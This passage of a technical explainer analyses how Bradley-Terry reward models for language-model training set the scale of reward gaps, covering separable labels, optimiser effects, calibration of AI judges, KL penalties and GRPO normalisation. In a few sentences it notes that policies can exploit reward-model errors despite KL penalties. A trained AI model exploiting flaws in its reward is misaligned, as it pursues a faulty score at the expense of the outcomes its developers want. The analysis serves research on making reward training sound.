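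The fast rate also requires an estimator that discards every parameter value that contradicts a label. Reward models are instead trained by minimising the logistic loss, which generally gives the slower rate at best on the same error-free labels. Jourdan and Flammarion show that this training method can converge to the wrong value even with unlimited data.

The accuracy of reward gaps also depends on how the pairs are chosen. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies scores that are linear in known features. A learner given ready-made comparisons can efficiently learn to predict new ones, but for many data distributions it cannot recover the weights, even from error-free answers. It can recover them if it chooses the comparisons itself. Preference datasets are usually ready-made, so a reward model can predict its labeller's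 choices well and still get the reward gaps wrong.

### Where a finite scale comes from

If the best-fitting rewards are finite, something has stopped the gaps between them from growing without limit. The cause may be the labeller's own randomness, disagreement between labellers whose answers the developer has pooled, or a reward model too limited to represent the labeller's order. Only the first is consistent with reading a gap as the strength of one labeller's preference.

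Pooling labels from people who disagree can produce finite reward gaps even when nobody answers at random. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Judging with Confidence* that qualified annotators often disagree because they define the problem differently or hold different values. Suppose 90% of labellers always rank three responses A, B, C and the other 10% always rank them C, B, A. The response the majority prefers then wins 90% of the labels in every pair. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of labels for each pair gives gaps of 1.63 between neighbours and 3.27 between A and C. The fitted model therefore predicts that A beats C 96% of the time and that A beats B, and B beats C, 84% of the time, when the actual rate is 90% for all three pairs.

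Even on a single pair, a reward gap fitted to pooled labels measures the size of the majority, not how strongly people prefer one response. The gap is infinite if everyone slightly prefers A, but only about 0.4 if 60% strongly prefer A and 40% slightly prefer B.

Reward gaps can also be finite when the reward model cannot represent the labeller's total order, as in the earlier two-feature example. The gaps then measure how badly the model fits.

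To separate these causes, a developer can ask the same labeller the same question again to measure randomness, and record who gave each label to reveal disagreement between people. If the best-fitting gaps keep growing when the developer adds features or parameters, the earlier model's limits were restricting them.

One labeller's randomness is still an imperfect measure of preference strength. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference from conflict. Choosing whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is hard because neither matters, while choosing between one's mother and 1,000 strangers is hard because both matter a great deal. A person forced to choose might answer either question almost at random, and the Bradley-Terry model would then give both pairs a gap near zero. Flanigan and Si show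 that such models reduce all the reasons on each side to one difference in scores and treat the rest as noise.

Developers can partly control how random an AI labeller's choices are by setting its sampling temperature, T. A language model that answers directly gives each of the symbols "A" and "B" a score, called a logit. If A's logit exceeds B's by ℓ, the model picks A with probability σ(ℓ/T), and the reward gap estimated from many repeated labels is ℓ/T. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every gap, and a temperature of zero makes every gap infinite, but neither changes which response the model favours.

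### Asking an AI labeller how strong its preference is

Instead of sampling repeatedly, a developer could read the probability of "A" directly from the labelling model, or ask the model to state one. These probabilities show how far apart two responses are only if they are calibrated, meaning that A wins in about 80% of the pairs where the labeller gives it an 80% probability.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both methods on 490 pairs. The table shows its results for the highest and lowest stated probabilities, with each rate converted to a gap.

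| Method | Average stated probability of A | Observed wins for A | Gap from stated probability | Gap from observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 3.89 | 0.45 |
| Token probabilities, 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | −3.48 | −0.80 |
| Probability stated in words, 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| Probability stated in words, 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | −1.59 | −1.99 |

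Token probabilities exaggerated the gap more than eightfold at the top of the range. Asking for a probability reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12, but the answers in the middle of the range were unreliable. A won 46% of the pairs with an average stated probability of 0.69 and 53% of those with an average of 0.43, so these answers put the pairs in the wrong order.

Other tests had similar results. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges' confidence is well above their accuracy. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) found that one existing confidence measure, applied to Llama3-8B, did not rise steadily with human agreement, while a confidence estimator trained for the purpose did.

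Li and colleagues compared the calibration error of several methods on two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Share of 10 sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.217 |
| Stated probability after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
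| Token probabilities with a fitted temperature | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| Model retrained to state accurate probabilities | 0.088 | 0.102 |

Sampling ten answers was no better than reading the token probabilities once, so a model's own randomness was a poor guide to the target rates. The fitted temperature divides all the logits by one number chosen to match a separate set of labels. For Gemma, this removed about a third of the error without changing which response the model favoured. The model's output already gave the order of the responses, but setting the scale required the separate labels.

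In these tests, Li and colleagues took ten votes per pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people, using a randomly chosen persona for each vote. A well-calibrated score therefore means agreement with a simulated population, and how much that population disagrees depends on the personas.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compares AI labels with human votes. Eight AI judges each assessed about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 language models, and Kargi and Salinas fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each language model. The judges' rankings correlated closely with the human ranking (0.87 to 0.98), but the gaps between scores were too large, with strong models scored too high and weak ones too low. The average error was between 28 and 63 Elo points, where 174 points equal one unit of Bradley-Terry score.

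Each language model took part in about 900 comparisons, and a small regularisation term kept every score finite. The distances between scores were still wrong, because the judges' verdicts were more one-sided than people's votes.

The judges had also rated each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the differences between these ratings helped show how far apart the models were. The median difference was 1.54 between one of the strongest models and one of the weakest, and 0.61 between two of the strongest. Kargi and Salinas converted each difference s into a soft label σ(k·s), fitting k so that the probabilities were calibrated. This reduced the average error to 17.9 Elo points, or about 0.1 units of score. The method needs human votes on other models to establish the human scale, but none on the model being rated.

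Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" raise the same question of units. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that turns four grades into soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. For a pair considered alone, these labels give reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The grades themselves don't justify these numbers, and using 0.99 for the top grade would raise its gap to 4.60.

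Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data, and their models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Unlike plain comparisons, grades indicate which gaps are larger. But if a model places every training pair strictly inside the right grade, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same number greater than 1 improves the fit, so there is again no finite best fit.

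Labellers can state how much better one response is in a unit that doesn't depend on the model, such as money. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs, which took 6 to 10% longer per pair than asking only for a winner. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the winners. That comparison favours the model trained on amounts, because Bradley-Terry gaps are not in units of money. But the labellers did offer more for large improvements than for small ones, such as 6.34 for a real answer instead of an error message and 0.13 for a slightly more formal and informative answer.

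## How reward gaps grow during training

When the data are separable, no finite rewards maximize the likelihood, so the size of the learned rewards depends on how the developer trains the model. The case of a single pair that always gets the same label has an exact solution, which shows how slowly the reward gap can grow.

### One pair with two free scores

Suppose A beats B every time and each has its own score. The loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ = r_A − r_B. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which here raises r_A and lowers r_B at the same rate, 1 − σ(Δ). If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous (gradient flow), the gap grows at the rate

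dΔ/dt = 2(1 − σ(Δ)) = 2/(1 + e^Δ).

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from a gap of zero gives

Δ + e^Δ = 2t + 1.

For large t the exponential dominates, and Δ is close to log 2t. The gap is 4.57 at t = 50 and 9.21 at t = 5,000, so training 100 times as long adds only about 4.6 to the gap.

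If A wins only a share p of the labels, the rate becomes 2(p − σ(Δ)), which reaches zero at the finite estimate.

| Training time t | Gap if A wins 100% | Gap if A wins 90% | Gap if A wins 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2.18 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 4.57 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 6.90 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 9.21 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

With enough training, the last two columns stop changing, and the developer's settings no longer affect them. The gap in the 100% column keeps growing, and once it is large, doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps adds about 0.69. At t = 5,000 the model's predicted probability that A wins is 99.99%, and it would be the same even if the dataset contained only one label.

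A pair's reward gap also depends on how often the pair appears in the data. If a tabular model is trained on many unrelated pairs, a pair that appears ten times gets a gradient ten times as large as a pair that appears once and has the same gap. After long training, the repeated pair's gap is larger by about log 10, or 2.3, although the labels were unanimous for both.

### The maximum-margin direction

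With many comparisons, the gaps grow at different rates. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the long-run pattern for linear models. Applied to a linear reward w · φ, their theorem covers completely separable data and gradient descent with a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

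w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every comparison a reward gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. The length of w, called its norm, therefore grows like log t, while its direction approaches that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction: among all weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing this way makes the smallest reward gap as large as possible.

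Each comparison contributes to the weight update in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is close to e^(−gap) when the gap is large. A comparison with a gap of 10 therefore contributes about 150 times less than one with a gap of 5. As training continues, the updates soon come mostly from whichever comparisons have the smallest gaps at that point.

Suppose three responses each have a free score, and a labeller compares every pair and always ranks them in the order A, B, C. The maximum-margin scores are then 1, 0 and −1. Longer rankings also get evenly spaced scores if the labeller compares every pair of neighbours. This spacing comes from the optimiser rather than the labels, so the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C tend to a ratio of 1 even if A is barely better than B and B is far better than C.

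If the data are only quasi-separable, some gaps converge while others keep growing. In the earlier example with difference vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the first weight stays at 0 and the second grows like log t. According to Soudry and colleagues, Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky analyzed data that are not completely separable but still drive the weights to infinity.

### How slowly the direction settles

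The loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the error in the direction usually falls only like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, so a real training run may stop long before the direction is close to its limit.

Suppose a linear model is trained on two comparisons. The responses in one differ only on the first feature, by 1, and the responses in the other differ only on the second feature, by 3. Each reward gap then grows separately. If the loss is the sum over both comparisons, the gap Δ at training time t for a pair at distance s satisfies Δ + e^Δ = s²t + 1.

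| Training time t | Gap at distance 1 | Gap at distance 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.07 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.80 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.41 | 1.2 |

The ratio starts at 9 and tends to 1, the maximum-margin value. For most of training, the gap mainly reflects how much the model's representations of the two responses differ, although both labels are equally certain.

*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies the start of training for the exponential loss e^(−gap), which behaves like the Bradley-Terry loss when gaps are large. In Bao's simulations on two datasets, the direction of the weights came close to its final value early on, while their norm kept growing slowly. Bao proved a weaker version of this. With the difference vectors scaled to length at most 1, let γ be the smallest gap that the best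 weight vector of length 1 achieves. Fast alignment is typically guaranteed only up to a cosine of about √γ between the weights and the maximum-margin direction. For γ = 0.25, this is an angle of 60 degrees, compared with about 76 degrees from the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm.

An angle of 60 degrees allows a lot of error, but the result is consistent with a linear model learning most of the order of the responses early and then enlarging the reward gaps for the rest of training.

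### Neural networks and other optimisers

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the theory in 2019 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A network of L layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms has this property. Once such a network fits its training data well enough, its output gaps grow roughly like log t, as in the linear case, and its parameter norm grows like (log t)^(1/L). The direction of the parameters tends towards solutions of the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but these solutions may not have the largest possible margin.

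Standard transformers are not homogeneous in this sense. They contain normalisation layers, whose output hardly changes when their input is multiplied by a constant, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

According to Bao's summary of recent work on linear models, training with a large learning rate oscillates at first, while the weights find an approximate maximum-margin direction, then stabilises and converges. A very large learning rate can also speed up the slow approach to that direction.

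The optimiser probably matters more for the reward scale. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In the single-pair example, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows, but this division largely cancels the shrinkage. With a small constant learning rate, the gap then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, until the gradient is small compared with the constant that Adam adds to the divisor. Training for ten times as many steps can multiply the gap by nearly ten, whereas gradient descent would add 2.3 to it. The logarithmic law therefore doesn't predict well how fast rewards grow under Adam. Soudry and colleagues also note that Adam changes the direction that the weights approach.

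AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate η per step, while a decay of λ removes ηλ times the weight. The two balance when the weight is about 1/λ, which in principle limits how large it can grow. But decay takes around 1/(ηλ) steps to have much effect. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a decay of 0.1, that is more than 3 million steps, while one pass through 50,000 comparisons in batches of 128 takes about 400 steps.

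Bao lists separate results on maximum-margin behaviour for transformers, Adam and AdamW. The theorems described here do not cover a complete transformer trained for one pass with AdamW and a falling learning rate. They explain why such a model's reward gaps might keep growing, but not how fast.

### Why test loss can rise while accuracy holds

Developers encountered the problem as overfitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, because further epochs quickly and obviously worsened the validation loss.

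The loss can rise even if the model ranks responses as well as before. Suppose a model ranks every training pair and 75% of new pairs correctly, with reward gaps of the same size for all pairs.

| Size of every gap | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.26 | 75% |

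The test loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, where the fitted probability matches the accuracy. At larger gaps, each wrongly ranked pair adds a loss roughly equal to the gap, while the loss on correctly ranked pairs has little room to fall. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so it does not show that the test loss is rising.

Consistent with this explanation, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant fall in evaluation accuracy when reward models were trained for five epochs. Its datasets included Stack Exchange questions and comparisons from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, so the result does not show what happened to accuracy in InstructGPT's reward model. The InstructGPT paper's training details mention only the loss for that model.

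Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced the rise in loss under more controlled conditions. They replaced the labels in an existing set of human comparisons with random draws from a Bradley-Terry model, whose true rewards came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels, and the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. Because the true reward gaps were finite, the labeller could not have caused unlimited growth in the learned gaps.

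One explanation for growing reward gaps is that some comparisons appear too rarely. Suppose response 1 has a true reward of 1 and responses 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. A labeller compares 1 with 2 a thousand times, but 1 with 3 only once. Response 1 loses that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it loses, the best-fitting reward for response 3 is infinitely higher than the reward for response 1.

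Stopping training early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent from equal scores makes each score proportional to the item's wins minus its losses. Response 1 would typically have about 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of 461, while response 3 has a difference of 1. The better response is therefore well ahead after one step, although unlimited training would reverse the order.

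An epoch contains many steps, but training for only one epoch still limits how far the reward gaps grow. During the first pass, every label is new to the model, so the gaps grow only as far as the patterns learned from earlier labels help predict later ones. Random disagreement among labellers limits this growth. In later passes, the model can lower its loss by fitting labels it has already seen, including those that are the result of chance.

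Training on fresh data limits reward gaps only if the labels are noisy. If an AI labeller follows a total order, its new labels are consistent with the old ones, and a model that can predict them will keep increasing its reward gaps.

*RLBFF* (2025) still trained Bradley-Terry reward models for only one epoch because they are "known to overfit" beyond it, while it trained generative reward models for three. It used AdamW and searched over learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The choice of learning rate also changes the reward scale, whatever the selection criterion. In the single-pair example, tripling the learning rate adds about 1.1 to a large gap under gradient descent but can nearly triple the gap under Adam.

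### Measured gaps on human labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) partly show how large the gaps become on human labels. They trained ten reward models on the same public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, changing only the order of the data. For each pair, they averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected responses over the ten models.

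| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to give a singer's home address | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |
| Asks what kind of running the user likes | Asks what kind of program the user wants | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| The labeller's choice between two answers on how to study for a test | The other answer | −5.86 | 0.75 |

The average reward gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on balance the models favored the rejected response in those pairs. The maximum-margin theorem does not describe these models, because it applies only after a model has separated its training data by ranking every pair correctly.

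Some gaps were nonetheless very large. One pair had a gap of 9.16, which means odds of about 9,500 to 1. Among the 500 validation pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4's labels agreed with the human labels 95.6% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 3.1. This comparison is rough, because 9.16 comes from a single pair and agreement between two labellers is not one labeller's error rate, but it suggests that the largest gaps were too large for how reliable the labels were.

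In another experiment, a model trained on only the tenth of the data with the largest reward gaps quickly reached a training loss of nearly zero, while its validation loss rose. These pairs had few of the contradictions that limit the gaps in the full dataset, as would pairs labelled by a very consistent AI.

### Where the growth happens in the network

The measurements so far concern models from 2024 or earlier. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the growth inside newer models, including Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The study used 51,200 pairs of responses labeled by ArmoRM, another reward model. ArmoRM gives each response a numerical score, so apart from ties its labels follow a total order for each prompt.

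If W stands for the weights of the last layer and h for the network's final representation of the text (its hidden state), the reward gap is

Δ = ‖W‖ · ‖h_w − h_l‖ · cos ψ,

where h_w and h_l are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and ψ is the angle between W and their difference. Training can enlarge the gap through any of the three factors.

Over one epoch, the norm of W stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the average distance between the two hidden states grew throughout. The distances also became more spread out, with more pairs very far apart. Hong and colleagues conclude that the rewards grow because these distances grow, not because the last layer's weights do. The curves nearly show how reward gaps change during training, but they leave out the angle, which can also change.

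They explain the steady norm of W by its gradient, whose size is the product of σ(−Δ) and the distance between the hidden states. The gradient stays small because the distance is small early in training and σ(−Δ) is small later. The learning rate suggests a simpler explanation. With batches of 128, the epoch has 400 steps, and the learning rate peaks at 3 × 10⁻⁶ before falling to zero. If the optimiser was Adam, no weight in the last layer could move by much more than 0.0006 over the epoch, while a typical weight starts at about 0.02. The last layer would have had little time to grow, but small changes to the billions of parameters below it could still add up to a large change in the hidden states.

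Even with such consistent labels, the two models predicted only about 85% of ArmoRM's choices between other responses to the same prompts. If all the gaps were the same size, the loss on these new pairs would be lowest at a gap of log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. Prediction errors can therefore limit the useful reward scale much as label noise does.

Hong and colleagues argue that the spreading of hidden states also makes the models worse at ranking unfamiliar responses. To test this, they added terms to the loss that separately push the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down. This lowered accuracy for all four models tested. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rank correlation with ArmoRM on new prompts and responses from new models fell from 0.587 to 0.556. But the extra terms also tie the rewards to a fixed zero point, so the experiment changed more than the reward scale.

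### Similar responses get smaller updates

The distance between hidden states also affects how much the model learns from each pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the size of an update into two factors: the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), which is large when the model ranks a pair wrongly, and the sensitivity of the reward gap to the parameters. This sensitivity equals the distance ‖h_w − h_l‖ for the last layer, and they show under a smoothness assumption that it is at most a constant times that distance for the rest of the network.

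In gemma-2b-it, the correlation between the distance between hidden states and the full sensitivity was 0.93. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with more distant hidden states had clearly larger gradients.

This matters most when a small difference decides which response is right. In one example, two programs to find the largest prime factor of a number differ by a single character. The correct program checks whether a candidate factor j is prime, while the wrong one checks the original number n. The standard Bradley-Terry model ranked this pair wrongly. By contrast, the model represents a refusal and a harmful answer very differently, so such a pair gets a large update even when the model's error on it is no larger. Reasoning had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient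 of the categories in the RewardBench test set.

One experiment tested whether the imbalance does harm by weighting each pair inversely to its distance. Over five runs on 40,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on reasoning from 65.3% to 70.5%, while accuracy on safety hardly changed. The gain varied between runs, but it supports the view that ordinary training neglects pairs whose responses look alike.

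In the linear example above, the gap for the pair at distance 3 was at first nine times as large as the gap for the pair at distance 1, and only very long training would have evened them out. A reward model trained for one epoch is probably still in that early phase. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum rather than Adam, but Adam would not remove the effect, because it rescales the updates to each parameter, not each pair's contribution. They found that the average distance shifted substantially during training on both of their 80,000-pair datasets, so the balance between pairs keeps changing as the model learns.

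### Comparing human and AI labels

None of these experiments compares how the gaps grow when the same reward model is trained on human labels and on AI labels for the same pairs. The single-pair table suggests that the gaps should level off early in training if human labellers disagree about a pair, but keep growing if an AI labeller always makes the same choice.

A large network trained for many epochs on one label per pair could fit both sets of labels, and the reward gaps would grow in both cases. The difference should be clearest with several labels per pair, or in a single pass through a large dataset. Both models would need the same learning rate and number of steps.

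## What an undetermined reward scale does to the trained policy

With separable labels, the training settings determine the reward scale. This scale affects reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which uses the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can produce very different policies. It doesn't affect choosing the best of several responses, which uses only the order.

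### The reward scale acts like the KL coefficient

For a single prompt, the best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. Write r(y) for the reward of response y, and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

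The term β log Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

The rewards enter this formula only through r/β. Multiplying every reward by c therefore has the same effect as dividing β by c. Multiplying both by the same factor changes nothing, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. For two responses with a reward gap of Δ, the formula becomes

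π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp(Δ/β).

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, β is 2, and a labeller always prefers A. In the earlier single-pair example, the reward gap was 4.57 at t = 50, so the trained policy produces A about 91% of the time. Training the reward model 100 times as long raises the gap to 9.21, and the policy then produces A about 99% of the time. The effect is larger for a rare response. If the reference policy produces A only 1% of the time and every other response has the same reward as B, the two gaps raise the probability of A to 9% and 50%.

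When a developer lowers β, the policy tends to move further from the reference and produce less diverse outputs, and it may exploit flaws in the reward (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Training the reward model for longer can have the same effects without any change to β.

Developers usually tune β. Fisch and colleagues, for example, tried seven values between 0.01 and 100 for their variants of direct preference optimisation. Tuning can compensate for rewards that are all too large by the same factor, but not for gaps that have grown unevenly. If two prompts have equally certain labels but reward gaps of 2 and 10, then at β = 2 the policy gives the better response 73% of the time on the first prompt and 99.3% on the second. Raising β to lower the second percentage also weakens training on the first prompt.

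### Uses that depend only on order

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards, such as multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves this accuracy unchanged.

The same is true of best-of-n selection, where the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The number n limits how far the output can move from the reference policy, since selection can make a response at most n times as likely. With n = 16, a response that the reference policy generates once in a million attempts appears at most 16 times in a million, however high its reward.

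A KL penalty gives much weaker protection against an error of this kind. At β = 0.1, if the reward model mistakenly scores that response 1.4 above all the others, the optimal policy produces it 55% of the time. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, so a modest reward can outweigh the penalty for a huge change. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that KL penalties are too weak to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors on responses that the preference data cover poorly. The argument applies to both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation.

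### What normalisation removes

Many training programs rescale rewards before using them. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a developer can divide all the rewards by their standard deviation across many prompts. This removes a scale factor common to all the rewards but leaves the differences in scale between prompts.

Dividing the reward by its standard deviation removes the inflation only if the program does it before subtracting the KL penalty. In the usual PPO setup, according to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the program subtracts the penalty from the reward and trains the policy on the result. Dividing that result by its standard deviation shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so an inflated reward still outweighs the penalty.

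Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) normalises separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage,

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. The KL penalty is a separate term. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore removes a separate factor for each prompt, which is more than a common factor.

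Dr. GRPO, however, a variant described by Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms that a factor shared by all the responses to a prompt then survives. This is mainly a problem for learned rewards. The automatic checkers that Bay and Yearick study give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward scale is known from the start.

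Even full GRPO leaves the relative spacing of rewards within a group.

| Rewards of three responses | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1.41, −0.59, −0.82 |

The rewards have the same order in every row, but in the last row the top reward is well above the others. This gives the middle response a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. No advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which limits the damage. This bound is 1.41 for three responses and 2.65 for eight.

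With only two responses per group, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. Among the human-labelled pairs in the previous section, one had an average reward gap of 9.16 and another 0.003, yet both would get the same advantages. Vojnovic and Yun derive a formula for the policy that such training settles on. At β = 0.04, the default in a popular software library when they wrote, the formula gives the better of two responses that start out equally likely a final probability of 98%, whatever the size of the reward gap. The policy no longer depends on how long the reward model trained, but a near-tie now changes it as much as a clear win does.

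Normalising by prompt also discards meaningful differences in scale. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to planning vehicle paths, describes the division as weighting each group by the inverse of its standard deviation, and warns that this distorts training when reward scales encode priorities. If a reward model correctly gave a spelling mistake a small gap and dangerous medical advice a large one, GRPO would make the two equally important. PPO with normalisation across prompts would keep this difference, but also any that arose only because one pair appeared more often in the data.

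*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) warns that including the KL penalty in the reward before group normalisation changes what the policy is trained to maximise, because normalisation makes the objective nonlinear in the reward.

### Larger advantages for the top responses

The spacing between rewards may explain the results of an experiment with reward models for generated video. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to pass or fail single videos, then built pairs in which a passing video is preferred to a failing one. They trained one reward model on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a second model, they added pairs of passing videos with a soft label of ½, which pulls the rewards of passing videos together. They then used each reward model to train the video generator HunyuanVideo with a version of GRPO.

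| | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity of videos | Motion quality of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Ordinary loss | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With tied pairs | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The two reward models are almost equally accurate, but the one trained with ties improved the videos about twice as much. Lian and colleagues found that the ordinary loss gave larger advantages to the top-ranked videos in each group, and they argue that the generator then overfits to whatever features led to those unusually high rewards.

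Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a larger reward scale alone cannot have produced the larger advantages. The likelier cause is unevenly spaced rewards, as in the row with 10, 1 and 0. The ordinary loss never compares two passing videos, so the labels don't limit how far apart their rewards can drift.

A smaller gap between rewards did not by itself improve results. When Lian and colleagues added a term that trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail, the average gap between good and bad videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. Accuracy barely changed, but motion quality fell from 0.330 to 0.115. They suggest that the extra term pushed the rewards towards two values and hid finer differences in quality.

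The tied pairs do not give this dataset a finite estimate either. If each video has a single verdict, failing videos never win, so the reward gap between the passing and failing groups would still be infinite in a tabular model.

### One wrong label and an infinite lead

A reward gap can also grow without limit in the wrong direction. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, option 1 has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0, but option 1 is compared with option 3 only once. If option 3 wins that comparison, its lead in estimated reward becomes infinite. A policy trained to maximise the estimated reward then always chooses option 3 and earns a true reward of 0.

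In practice, training stops while the lead is still finite. The table shows the best policy at β = 1 if the reference policy chooses all three options equally often and option 1's reward is 1 above option 2's.

| Estimated lead of option 3 over option 1 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the true value) | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 0 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 1 | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| 2 | 11% | 4% | 84% |
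| 5 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99.1% |

Only option 1 has any true reward, so its probability equals the policy's average true reward, which is 0.33 under the reference policy. Once option 3 leads option 1 by 1 in learned reward, training makes the policy worse than the reference for every β. With a = 1/β, the three options have weights e^a, 1 and e^(2a). Option 1's probability is below a third because the other two weights sum to more than twice its own. The difference, 1 + e^(2a) − 2e^a, equals (e^a − 1)², which is always positive. For a given β, a larger lead lowers option 1's probability further.

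Zhu and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons may not help if the rare pair stays rare. If each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of pairing options 1 and 3, the dataset contains exactly one such comparison with probability of about 0.37. That comparison is wrong with probability 0.27, so the chance of having exactly one and its being wrong is about 0.10. Their theorem gives a failure probability of at least 0.09 for every n above 500.

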